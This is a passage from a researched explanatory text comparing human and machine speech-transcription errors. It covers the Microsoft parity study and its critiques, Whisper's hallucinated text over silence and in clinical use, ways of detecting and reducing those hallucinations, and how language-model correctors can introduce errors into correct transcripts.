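In 2016 Microsoft ran its recogniser on telephone calls from a United States government test in 2000 and gave the same calls to professional transcribers. This allows a direct comparison of human and machine errors, which the mishearing experiments and the counts of recogniser errors don't, because they used different recordings. Microsoft's researchers concluded that the two sets of errors were surprisingly similar. A University of Washington team later examined the same transcripts and found systematic differences.

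### A tie on the error rate

In the Switchboard half of the test, strangers discuss a set topic, and in the CallHome half, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Each half contains 20 conversations and a little over 21,000 words.

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured human performance for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* through a transcription company to which Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings every week. One week they added the test calls without comment. One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the text. The recogniser still had separate acoustic and language models, as in Moore's day, but both now relied heavily on neural networks. People and machine received the same short stretches of speech, with the other side of the conversation removed.

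On Switchboard the machine had a word error rate of 5.8% and the people 5.9%. On CallHome the figures were 11.0% and 11.3%.

"Human" here means professionals working at their usual pace, and people can do better. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports a more careful attempt at IBM. Three hand-picked transcribers spent 12 to 14 times the length of each recording on it, and a fourth checked their work. The best of them had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. These transcribers could hear whole conversations, which may explain why they did so much better on CallHome.

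### Similar errors

Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, asked whether people and the machine made different errors despite their equal error rates. They first compared the error rates for each speaker. If the same speakers give people and machines trouble, the two sets of rates should rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Two CallHome speakers were outliers, with machine error rates of 37.5% and 64.7%, because the recogniser assumed one speaker per telephone line and they shared a line with someone who talked much more. Without them, the CallHome correlation was 0.80.

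Of the 40 Switchboard speakers, 36 also appear in the recordings that the recogniser learned from, and Saon and colleagues thought this had made it look more accurate than it was. Its error rate was 5.9% for those 36 speakers and 7.5% for the other four. But the transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, had similar rates of 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four were apparently just harder to understand.

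Stolcke and Droppo then listed the most common errors. The transcribers and the recogniser both wrote "is" for "was", "in" for "and" and "the" for "a", and both often left out "I", "it" and "and". The one clear exception was that the recogniser more often wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" for a hesitation such as "uh" or "um". It did this 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, compared with five and four times for the transcribers.

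A speaker says "uh" to keep the floor and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people use every available cue, including intonation and context, to tell the two apart because they have opposite functions. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that the recogniser confused them because the training transcripts, many of them typed quickly, labelled the two sounds inconsistently. Neither paper tests its explanation. The scoring also made the exception look more one-sided than it was. The researchers had deleted hesitations from the recogniser's output, so it could never make the opposite error. The confusion affected only about 0.2% of the words.

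Stolcke and Droppo also tested whether the machine's wrong words were nonsense more often than people's, with a guessing game at a speech-processing conference in New Orleans. A screen showed the correct text of one utterance, with the human and machine versions side by side and the differences highlighted. Visitors, most of whom knew something about speech processing, had to pick the human version. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, and people guessing at random would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The researchers had helped the players by telling them about "uh-huh", and a few misspellings in the human versions also gave the answer away.

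The game rules out an obvious difference but not a modest one, because with 353 trials the result is also compatible with a true success rate of 58%. The program picked utterances at random from those where the two versions differed, so it could include swaps like "is" for "was", which reveal little about who made them. A technical fault also prevented players from hearing the recordings, so they had only the text and could not tell whether the speaker had mumbled. A mistake on a clearly spoken word would have been better evidence of a machine than a mistake on a mumbled one.

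### Omissions and substitutions

Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, doubted that the lists of common errors showed much. Some of the listed errors had occurred only four times, and the words on the lists are among the most frequent in English, so anyone transcribing conversation will make many of their errors on words like "I" and "and". They therefore compared the errors on each class of word with how often that class occurred, and counted omissions separately from substitutions.

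They could not reproduce Microsoft's exact error rates, because the earlier paper had not fully described how it tidied the transcripts. They measured error rates of 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for people on Switchboard, and 12.9% and 14.0% on CallHome. Two standard statistical tests showed no significant difference, while a third test favoured the machine.

Figures that Xiong and colleagues had published already showed the main difference between the people and the machine. The table gives each type of error as a percentage of the words spoken.

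| Type of error | Switchboard, machine | Switchboard, people | CallHome, machine | CallHome, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Left out | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Inserted | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

On CallHome, people left out about twice as many words as the machine did, but the machine substituted about 60% more words than people did. Mansfield and colleagues found that the machine left out 49% fewer words than people on CallHome and 31% fewer on Switchboard.

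The size of the gap depended on the kind of word. Function words such as "the" and "of" accounted for the most errors, but people and the machine were generally closest on them. They differed more on content words, such as nouns and most verbs. On CallHome, the machine was 80% more likely than people to get a content word wrong, and about three times as likely to insert one that nobody had said. Some of its insertions came from splitting words, as when "jazzercise" became "jazz exercise". People mostly inserted little words that made a sentence more grammatical.

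The gap was widest for conversational words, which include "uh", "uh-huh" and the small words speakers use to steer a conversation. People missed 8% of them on Switchboard and over 13% on CallHome. The machine missed 65% fewer than people did but misrecognised 81% more.

Xiong and colleagues suggested that people may leave words out because they prefer to write nothing when they are unsure, or because professionals have to work fast. The IBM transcripts support the second reason. On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber left out "I" 20 times and "and" 18 times, while Microsoft's transcribers left them out 73 and 59 times.

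Commercial transcription services show a similar pattern. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) bought four transcripts of the Switchboard calls from three services. In every transcript, about 97% of the written words were correct. But the share of spoken words transcribed correctly ranged from 88% to 96%, and was lowest in the cheapest transcript, which was sold as a "first draft". The true range may be narrower, because overlapping speech made the two lowest-scoring transcripts harder to score.

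Haste may not be the only reason. Zayats, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, compared an early transcript of 1.3 million words of Switchboard with a carefully corrected version and found that the early transcribers had missed stumbles far more often than they had invented them. Someone who types "I I" when the speaker said "I I I" evidently noticed the stumble but miscounted the repetitions. Zayats and colleagues suspect that listeners follow a speaker with the help of many such hesitations and repetitions that they aren't aware of hearing.

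### How predictable the wrong words were

Mansfield and colleagues also measured how expected the wrong words were, using a quantity called surprisal. The surprisal of a word is high when a language model gives it a low probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. For each run of wrong words, the researchers worked out the average surprisal per word and subtracted it from the average for the words actually spoken:

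difference = surprisal of the right words − surprisal of the wrong words

In the earlier bride example, a model that uses the whole phrase "the father of the" might give "bride" a probability of 1/4 and "bribe" 1/1,024, to use invented numbers. Writing "bribe" then gives a difference of 2 − 10 = −8. Nonsensical errors like this lower the average, while errors that replace an unusual word with an expected one raise it.

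The machine's average for substitutions was 0.38 bits, against 0.23 for people. Each bit is a doubling of probability, so the machine's wrong words were typically about 1.3 times as probable as the right ones, and the people's about 1.2 times. If machines tended towards nonsense and people towards sense, the machine's average should have been the lower of the two.

Mansfield and colleagues suggest that this happened because their language model resembled the recogniser's and because people were drawing on knowledge of the world. The resemblance weakens the finding. A recogniser picks words that its own language model rates highly, so a similar model will tend to rate them highly too. Both models had learned from the Fisher collection of telephone calls. The measure therefore partly reflects how similar the two language models are. A model can also rate a word highly in a sentence that makes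 no sense, as Moore's three-word model did with "bribe".

The paper does not test whether the transcribers used their knowledge of the world. That knowledge would explain the result only if their wrong words made sense in ways that the language model could not detect.

A simpler possible explanation is the machine's difficulty with rare words. *ASR and Human Recognition Errors* (Mansfield, 2021), a dissertation that covers the same transcripts, reports that the machine misrecognised rare content words much more often than people did. The recogniser had a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and had to replace any other word with one of these. Replacing a rare word with a common one usually gives a positive difference, whatever the transcriber knows about the world.

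### Why the conclusions differ

The Microsoft and Washington papers disagree less about the facts than about what to count. Stolcke and Droppo looked at which words were wrong and whether a reader could tell if a person or the machine had made the error. Mansfield and colleagues looked at error rates over thousands of words. Such rates clearly show a tendency to leave out "uh-huh" that is almost impossible to notice in a single utterance, so people and the machine can differ systematically even though nobody can tell their transcripts apart one line at a time. Someone reading the transcript loses little from these omissions, but a program that holds a conversation has to detect whether the other person is following, which "uh-huh" helps to show.

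The comparison is also limited to one recogniser and one transcription company. Stolcke and Droppo acknowledge that cutting the calls into pieces deprived the transcribers of a possible advantage, because it removed context that people would normally use. But they also adjusted the format of the human transcripts by trial and error to fit the scoring rules, which they admit favoured the transcribers.

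The reference transcripts were not perfect either. When Faria and colleagues had a linguist correct the Switchboard references and then changed some scoring rules, the error rate of a later IBM recogniser fell from 4.6% to 2.3%. Most of the corrections concerned contractions such as "I'm", which the old references always spelled out. The "right" text is even less certain for other kinds of speech. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) found that four human transcripts of the same African American English recordings differed from one another by 10–20%.

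### Later comparisons

Later work has mostly confirmed that the same speech is difficult for both people and machines, but the finding that people leave out more words than machines do has not held up.

In 2019 IBM repeated its comparison on broadcast news. *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Thomas, Suzuki and colleagues) reports machine error rates of 6.5% and 5.9% on two test sets, against 3.6% and 2.8% for the best transcriber. The common errors overlapped again. On the larger set, the machine wrote "a" for "the" 21 times and the transcriber 19 times. But this time the machine left out more words than the transcriber, 2.2% on both sets against 0.8% and 0.6%. Most of the machine's omissions were short words such as "and" and "the". Thomas and colleagues think that speakers had not fully pronounced these words and that people worked them out from the rest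 of the sentence. The transcribers again worked slowly, taking 14 to 16 times the length of the recordings. Together with the earlier IBM transcripts, this suggests that the transcribers' omissions in Microsoft's test had a lot to do with working conditions.

People still transcribe some broadcasts more accurately than machines do. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a machine error rate of 5.14% on American religious radio, where two human transcripts of the same clips differed by 2.57%.

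Many recent recognisers also drop the conversational words that Microsoft's transcribers had missed. In *The timing bottleneck*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) tested five widely used recognisers on conversations in six languages. Their output had fewer interjections, function words and small words that open a speaker's turn than human transcripts. Some omissions are deliberate, because developers often design recognisers to leave out fillers and repetitions so that the text reads better, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). Other omissions are failures. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, omissions made up about 37% of the errors, and at one point the recogniser skipped eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words.

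The most direct recent comparison, *What the Filler?* (Wepner, Eckert and colleagues, 2025), tested 54 listeners and nine recognisers on 46 utterances from unscripted conversations in Austrian German, each with a hesitation or a restart. The listeners heard each recording twice, and the recognisers were all versions of two systems. The average error rate was 9.22% for the listeners and 19.29% for the recognisers, although five recognisers did better than several listeners.

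Wepner and colleagues then used a statistical method that repeatedly splits the words into groups with more errors and fewer errors. The most important factor was whether the neighbouring words were wrong. Among words with at least one wrong neighbour, 45.6% were wrong too. Errors were also more common in short words, in fast speech and where the speaker had broken off in mid-sentence. Removing the "uh" or "um" made no general difference. The method could have separated people from machines at any point, but it did so only once, among less common words with near-standard pronunciation. Machines got 4.7% of these wrong and people 2.6%. A transcript with more errors also has more words with wrong neighbours, so the split on neighbouring words may already reflect some of the machines' higher error rate. The study did not examine whether the wrong words made sense.

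The best current recognisers can transcribe noisy speech more accurately than people, but they still tend to do worse on the recordings that people find hard. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe clean speech, noisy speech, and noisy speech that software had tried to clean up. On the noisy speech that had not been cleaned up, the listeners got 85.6% of the words right and the best recogniser got 95.0%. Across all the recordings, the accuracy of recent recognisers correlated with the listeners' accuracy at 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 for two simpler models. Mixing clean and badly distorted recordings makes high correlations easier to obtain.

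These correlations also depend on how negative accuracy scores are treated. Accuracy falls below zero when the word error rate exceeds 100%, and de Oliveira and colleagues counted all such scores as zero. Without that adjustment, the correlation for one version of the recogniser Whisper dropped from 0.82 to 0.32.

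## Whisper's invented sentences

Most errors in the telephone test were wrong versions of something a caller had said. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022, also makes errors with no basis in the recording. It sometimes adds whole sentences to a transcript, and it can write text when nobody is speaking.

Whisper's developers knew of the problem from the start. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that larger versions of Whisper confused similar-sounding words less often, but that many of the remaining errors seemed "decidedly non-human/perceptual". Whisper got stuck repeating a phrase, skipped the first or last words of a segment, or wrote a transcript unrelated to the audio. The word error rate barely reflected these failures. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, four human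 transcription services did better than Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point.

### How the decoder keeps writing

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder takes up to 30 seconds of sound and turns it into lists of numbers. The decoder then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, a probability that *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) sets out in roughly this form:

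P(next token | audio, tokens written so far, instructions)

The instructions specify the language, among other things. In the simplest setting, Whisper adds the most probable token to the text so far and repeats the calculation until the most probable token is the marker that ends the transcript.

Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". It can generate text much as the trigram model of Jane Austen did, but guided by the audio. Unlike a classical recogniser, Whisper has a single probability that reflects both sound and text. When the sound contains no words, that probability depends mostly on the text.

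Suppose a clip contains only the hum of a room. The decoder might give "Thanks" a probability of 0.3 and the end marker 0.2 (all the numbers here are invented), with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens, so it writes "Thanks". It then gives "for" 0.6 and, after that, "watching" 0.9, because these words often occur together in the training text. Each token makes the next one more certain, although the hum contains no evidence for any of them.

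Whisper does have a check for silence. Its developers trained it to produce a special marker when a segment contains no speech, but they found that the marker's probability was not a reliable guide by itself. They therefore combined two conditions: this probability must be above 0.6, and the average log-probability of the written tokens must be below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. In the invented example the average is

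(ln 0.3 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.9) / 3 = −0.61

so the text survives, however high the probability of no speech. The check looks for hesitant text, and an invented sentence can be fluent enough to pass.

Loops have a related cause. The decoder takes its own output as input, so repeating a phrase can make it more likely to repeat the phrase again. Whisper can also use the transcript of the previous 30 seconds as context, which helps with ambiguous words but lets an error in one segment affect the next.

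Early versions of Whisper also guessed speakers' names, and were nearly always wrong. Many transcripts in the training data included the speaker's name, so the model learned to include one even though the audio rarely indicated what it was. Some further training on transcripts without names fixed the problem.

### Running the same recording twice

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) counted how often Whisper invented text in 2023, using interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to express oneself, and the others were a control group. Both groups talked about their lives, described pictures or retold fairy tales. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each.

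The researchers ran every segment through Whisper in April and again in May. They then reviewed by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the speaker had said. Comparing repeated runs in this way can also expose other kinds of machine error.

In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April and May transcripts both began with "Take the bread and add butter", which is wrong but recognisably based on the audio. Each then continued with different invented text that would be plausible in a recipe. The April version added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the May version added "dip them both in the mixed egg wash and coat".

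The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The two runs produced 312 hallucinated transcripts in total, so 125 segments had hallucinations in both runs and 62 in only one. The rate per transcript was about 1.2%. Koenecke and colleagues say they probably undercounted, because their method missed any hallucination that was the same in both runs.

"Careless Whisper" classed 38% of the hallucinated transcripts as harmful. Some added violence, as when a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella and Whisper added a "terror knife" and a number of killings. Others invented names, family relationships or illnesses. A third group imitated broadcasters and websites. When a speaker trailed off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

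Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The researchers suspected that pauses were the cause. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that also accounted for age, education and other factors, hallucinations were more likely in segments with a larger share of silence or more words. The effect of silence was modest, though. In the model, going from 15% silence to 41% raised the odds of a hallucination by about 28%.

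In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. Some decline was likely because they had chosen segments that had already produced hallucinations. But 125 of them had done so twice in a row, so chance can hardly explain a fall to 12. The researchers attribute the drop to updates OpenAI made in late November. In a random sample of 250 segments, they found one new hallucination.

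They also tried the 187 segments on recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The test was lopsided because it used only recordings on which Whisper had failed. Other companies' recognisers might fail on different recordings.

### Recordings without speech

Invented phrases can be hard to tell from badly misheard ones. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, avoided this problem by using recordings with no speech, where any text is a hallucination. They collected 301,317 files of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence, and removed everything labelled as containing voices or music. They tested Whisper large-v3, which wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

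Whisper often produced the same hallucinations. The table lists some of the most common, with capitals and punctuation removed, and gives each as a percentage of all hallucinations.

| Output | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| the | 2.50% |
| i m not sure what i m doing here | 0.54% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% |

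The two most common hallucinations account for about 35% of the total, and the ten most common for just over half. These errors are bizarre but far from random. Someone who had seen the list could more easily guess what Whisper would transcribe from the sound of a jackhammer than what a person would mishear in a noisy café.

Barański and colleagues trace the phrases to video transcripts in the training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that came with transcripts. "Thanks for watching" and a credit to Amara, a subtitling site, are typical of the ends of videos. A subtitler may put a credit over closing music or silence, and a model trained on such files would learn to write credits for music or silence. OpenAI has not published the dataset, so this is a strong inference from the phrases rather than a confirmed cause. Frieske and Shi's deliberately mismatched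 training recordings had a similar effect.

A clip's length seemed to matter more than the particular sound in it. The researchers took 200 clips and cut or repeated them to fixed lengths. Whisper hallucinated on 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at 20 and 62.3% at 30. These hallucinations usually differed from what it had written for the original clip.

Noise can also spoil the transcript of speech next to it. Whisper transcribed 80 short recordings of speech correctly. When the researchers added 30 seconds of non-speech sound before the speech, after it or both, they detected hallucinations, mostly loops of repeated text, in 44.5% of the new transcripts.

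### Seven recognisers on difficult recordings

Testing on real speech is harder, because a person has to compare each transcript with the recording. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues did this for seven recognisers in *HALAS* (2026). Three were OpenAI versions of Whisper, and a fourth, CrisperWhisper, was a modified version. The other three were Nvidia's Canary, Canary Flash and Parakeet.

The recordings were company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. The researchers ran all seven recognisers on 57,390 segments and chose those where the transcripts disagreed most, expecting these to be difficult and to provoke hallucinations. Ten paid annotators listened to the recordings and marked hallucinations. Two people checked each file and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

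All seven recognisers hallucinated. The share of the 3,611 files affected ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2, and averaged 30.9%. The researchers selected the recordings for difficulty, so these rates do not represent everyday use, but they do show that hallucination is not limited to OpenAI's models.

On average, a recogniser's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations, and its top thirty made up 75%. For Parakeet, the top ten made up 83%. Thirteen words and phrases appeared on all seven lists, among them "you", "okay", "thank you" and "the". The three OpenAI models had especially similar lists, while Parakeet's was the most distinctive. A second recogniser may therefore invent the same words as the first, although the overlap between lists does not measure how often this happens on the same recording.

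Two of the shared words, "ahead" and "question", sound like they come from earnings calls ("go ahead", "next question"), so some of the overlap may come from the kind of recording rather than the models.

Most of the shared inventions are single words, much less dramatic than the "terror knife" example. Barański and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to rate how severe the hallucinations were. It rated more than a quarter of those from even the milder recognisers as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker meant. People have not checked these ratings in the same way as they checked the hallucinations.

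### Detecting the inventions

The HALAS labels also make it possible to test programs that look for hallucinations. Such a program can fail by missing hallucinations or by raising false alarms. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, recall is the share of hallucinated transcripts that it finds, and the F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best hallucination detector in *HALAS* had an F1 score of 56.1% on Whisper large-v3. It missed about four in ten of the hallucinated transcripts, and nearly half of its alarms were false. It read the numbers inside three layers of Whisper's decoder after the transcript was complete. GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about 41%, even though they were given the correct transcript.

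Looking for odd language barely helped to detect hallucinations. The researchers used GPT-2, an early large language model, to measure how surprising each transcript was. Given one hallucinated transcript and one clean one, this measure would identify the hallucinated one at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It can flag an odd phrase like "the father of the bribe" if the model has enough context, but it is unlikely to flag an invented "thank you", because the phrase is so ordinary.

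A companion study by the same group, *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026), did better. It tracked the decoder's internal numbers through the whole transcript and reached an F1 score of 62.1%. Adding comparisons with the correct text raised the score to 68.3%, but a hospital or newsroom transcribing a new recording has no correct text to compare with.

Whisper's own confidence measures, including its probability of no speech, scored 23.6%. A program that flagged every transcript would have scored about 26%, since the published results imply that about 15% of the test transcripts contained a hallucination. Jasiński and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot separate hallucinations from ordinary trouble with bad audio.

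Three types of detector together missed 12% of the hallucinations. Nearly all of the missed ones were single small words such as "was" or "The", which only someone listening to the recording could have identified.

### Whisper in hospitals

The recording is therefore the best protection, but some hospitals were not keeping it. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. The company estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The tool erased the original audio for what Nabla called "data safety reasons".

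Nabla said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem. It had trained the tool further on medical language, and clinicians had to edit and approve each note. A clinician who remembers the visit may well notice an invented drug such as "hyperactivated antibiotics", an example from the investigation. An invented but ordinary symptom would be harder to spot, and without the audio nobody could check the note later. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains".

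The reporters also heard of rates much higher than 1.4%. A researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These were individual accounts, not controlled studies, and one of the reporters, Schellmann, had co-written *Careless Whisper*. Recording length helps reconcile the figures, because a long recording offers many chances for an error. If each sentence-length segment had a 1.2% chance of a hallucination, independently of the others, a recording of 100 segments would have a 70% chance of containing at least one.

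In *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024) tested Whisper on mock clinical interviews with three women, in preparation for a study of suicide prevention. Four of the 16 transcripts contained an invented sentence. One woman had been talking about her mother's death when Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much". Another transcript ended with a subtitle credit to a real person. Dolev and colleagues still found Whisper useful, and advised users to check the audio when in doubt.

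### Teaching Whisper to write nothing

The simplest remedy is to remove the silence before Whisper receives the recording. In the 2025 tests of speech with added noise, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%. Silero, a separate program that detects voices, reduced it to 8.0% by cutting out everything else. Also deleting loops and known phrases from the output reduced it to 6.5%.

Removing every phrase on a list of known hallucinations can also delete real speech, because people do say "thank you". Barański and colleagues left such common expressions off their list for this reason, so the list could not remove the most common hallucination.

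In June 2026, Aparin, Popov and colleagues reported in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that adjusting the encoder's internal numbers reduced Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech recordings from 86.88% to 27.33%.

In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (September 2026), Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's internal numbers on sounds that produced text with those on sounds that Whisper correctly rejected. Then, while Whisper was running, they removed the part of those numbers that best distinguished the two groups. Across three sizes of Whisper and three sets of sounds, the average hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. It fell to 3.74% when they made the change only for recordings that Whisper had already flagged as possibly silent.

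The more cautious method also made large-v3 throw out 2.86% of clear audiobook recordings as silence, and raised its word error rate on them from 4.06% to 6.17%. With the change always on, it threw out 10.50%. A version of Whisper with a separate voice detector hallucinated slightly more than large-v3 did with the cautious method, 5.24% against 4.09%, but it rejected no speech and had a word error rate of 2.67%. On these figures the voice detector looks like the better choice, though it requires running a second program.

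Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues for retraining instead, because companies often run Whisper with software that leaves out its built-in checks. Whisper large-v3 was still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, far more than its nearest open rival. Earlier attempts had trained Whisper on noise paired with an empty transcript. One such model learned to write less whether or not anyone was speaking. It wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for the original model. But when people really said the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, it recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for the original.

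Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of voices saying "thank you for watching" and thousands of similar phrases. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%) and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On 4,421 real recordings without voices, it still wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%. It also became less accurate across 58 languages.

### Whether people do the same

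The people who heard false words in noise or in songs were all mishearing a real voice. Whisper's "thanks for watching" is closer to the slips Reason described, since it is a frequent and familiar way to end a video. A tired typist might add the usual closing to a letter that the speaker had left unfinished. But the typist would still know whether anyone was talking, and Whisper's no-speech probability is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

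Whisper's short inventions resemble human errors more than its long ones do. Microsoft's transcribers also inserted little words, so a stray "the" in a transcript could have come from a person or the model. The transcribers did not add recipes or subtitle credits, but the telephone calls were full of speech, so they had few chances to invent anything over silence. For a direct comparison, people would need to hear long recordings of traffic, machinery and roosters, with the same instruction to type whatever was said.

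## Recognisers and correctors built on large language models

Whisper learned to write from transcripts of audio. Many newer systems rely on a large language model already trained on vast amounts of text. Such a model is far better at predicting what people are likely to say, but it has also been trained to answer questions and follow instructions, which a transcriber should not do with the words in a recording.

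### Two designs

In one design, the large language model takes audio as input. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*. An encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, as in Whisper, and a component called a projector converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. The model usually receives them with a written instruction to transcribe, then writes the transcript one token at a time. It has to learn from training which part of its input is an instruction and which part to transcribe.

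The other design keeps an existing recogniser and has a large language model correct its text without access to the recording. In their survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) distinguish correction from two other ways of adding a language model. In fusion, the model's scores influence the recogniser while it is still choosing words. In rescoring, the model ranks the recogniser's finished candidates. In correction, the model writes a new transcript, which may differ from all of those candidates. The survey gives correction the lowest robustness rating of the five types of method it covers.

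Correctors can still be useful. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model first checks whether a sentence contains an error, and leaves it alone if not. Otherwise, the model follows four steps: find the wrong word, work out its pronunciation, list words that sound similar, and choose the one that fits. In the paper's example, "Because he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", the wrong word is "bread" and the one that fits is "breed". On one set of Chinese recordings, the method reduced the share of wrong characters by up to 21%.

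### Errors that read well

A model that uses the whole sentence should easily correct "the father of the bribe" to "the father of the bride". But a corrector without the recording can only make the text more plausible, and the most plausible text is not always what the speaker said.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, give examples from medical dictation, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the corrector. Gemini correctly changed "forxa" to the drug name "forxiga", but it changed "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin" when the speaker had said "oxiconazole". Oxiconazole treats fungal infections, and OxyContin is an opioid painkiller. Gemini also changed "loss of hair", which was correct, to "loss of hearing".

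A pharmacist who reads "oxyconosol" can see that something is wrong and can probably guess the drug from the sound. "Oxycontin" gives no warning.

The study also has some evidence that this happens more widely. On synthetic Russian recordings, text-only correction of another recogniser's output lowered the word error rate from 3.79% to 3.26%, but raised the character error rate, the same calculation done letter by letter, from 0.79% to 1.23%. Fewer words were wrong after correction, but the wrong words were further from the right ones. Kudryavtsev and colleagues think the model was replacing whole words instead of fixing their spelling. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover slightly different recordings.

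### Repairs and breakages

Kudryavtsev and colleagues measured how often correction does harm, using 2,260 synthetic Russian utterances, 270 utterances from Russian audiobooks and 284 from English medical dictation. Gemini transcribed each recording and then corrected its own draft, once from the text alone and once with the recording. It also corrected a separate recogniser's output in both ways. The table gives the break-rate, the percentage of error-free transcripts that had at least one error after correction.

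| Text being corrected | Recordings | Without audio | With audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's own draft | Synthetic Russian | 31.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini's own draft | Russian audiobooks | 16.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini's own draft | English medical | 12.8 | 2.3 |
| Another recogniser's output | Synthetic Russian | 18.1 | 2.6 |
| Another recogniser's output | Russian audiobooks | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Another recogniser's output | English medical | 13.8 | 6.9 |

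Without the audio, Gemini introduced errors into 13–32% of its own correct drafts. Some of these errors were only changes in spelling, and the figures for audiobooks and medical dictation are based on few error-free transcripts.

The average word error rate hides this damage because repairs offset it. Suppose a recogniser produces 1,000 transcripts of ten words each, 600 of them perfect and 400 with one wrong word. The error rate is then 400 in 10,000, or 4.00%. Each repair removes one wrong word and each breakage adds one. The counts below are invented, but the break-rates are close to those for Gemini's drafts of the audiobooks.

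| | Without audio | With audio |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty transcripts repaired | 100 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Correct transcripts broken | 96 of 600 | 6 of 600 |
| Wrong words remaining | 396 | 346 |
| Word error rate | 3.96% | 3.46% |

Without the audio, the corrector barely changes the error rate. It scores 3.96%, the same as a corrector that repaired four transcripts and broke none, but it introduced errors into 96 transcripts that had been correct.

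Inserted words complicate the real figures. Kudryavtsev and colleagues split every change in the error rate into three parts:

reduction in word error rate = (words repaired − words broken + insertions removed) / words spoken

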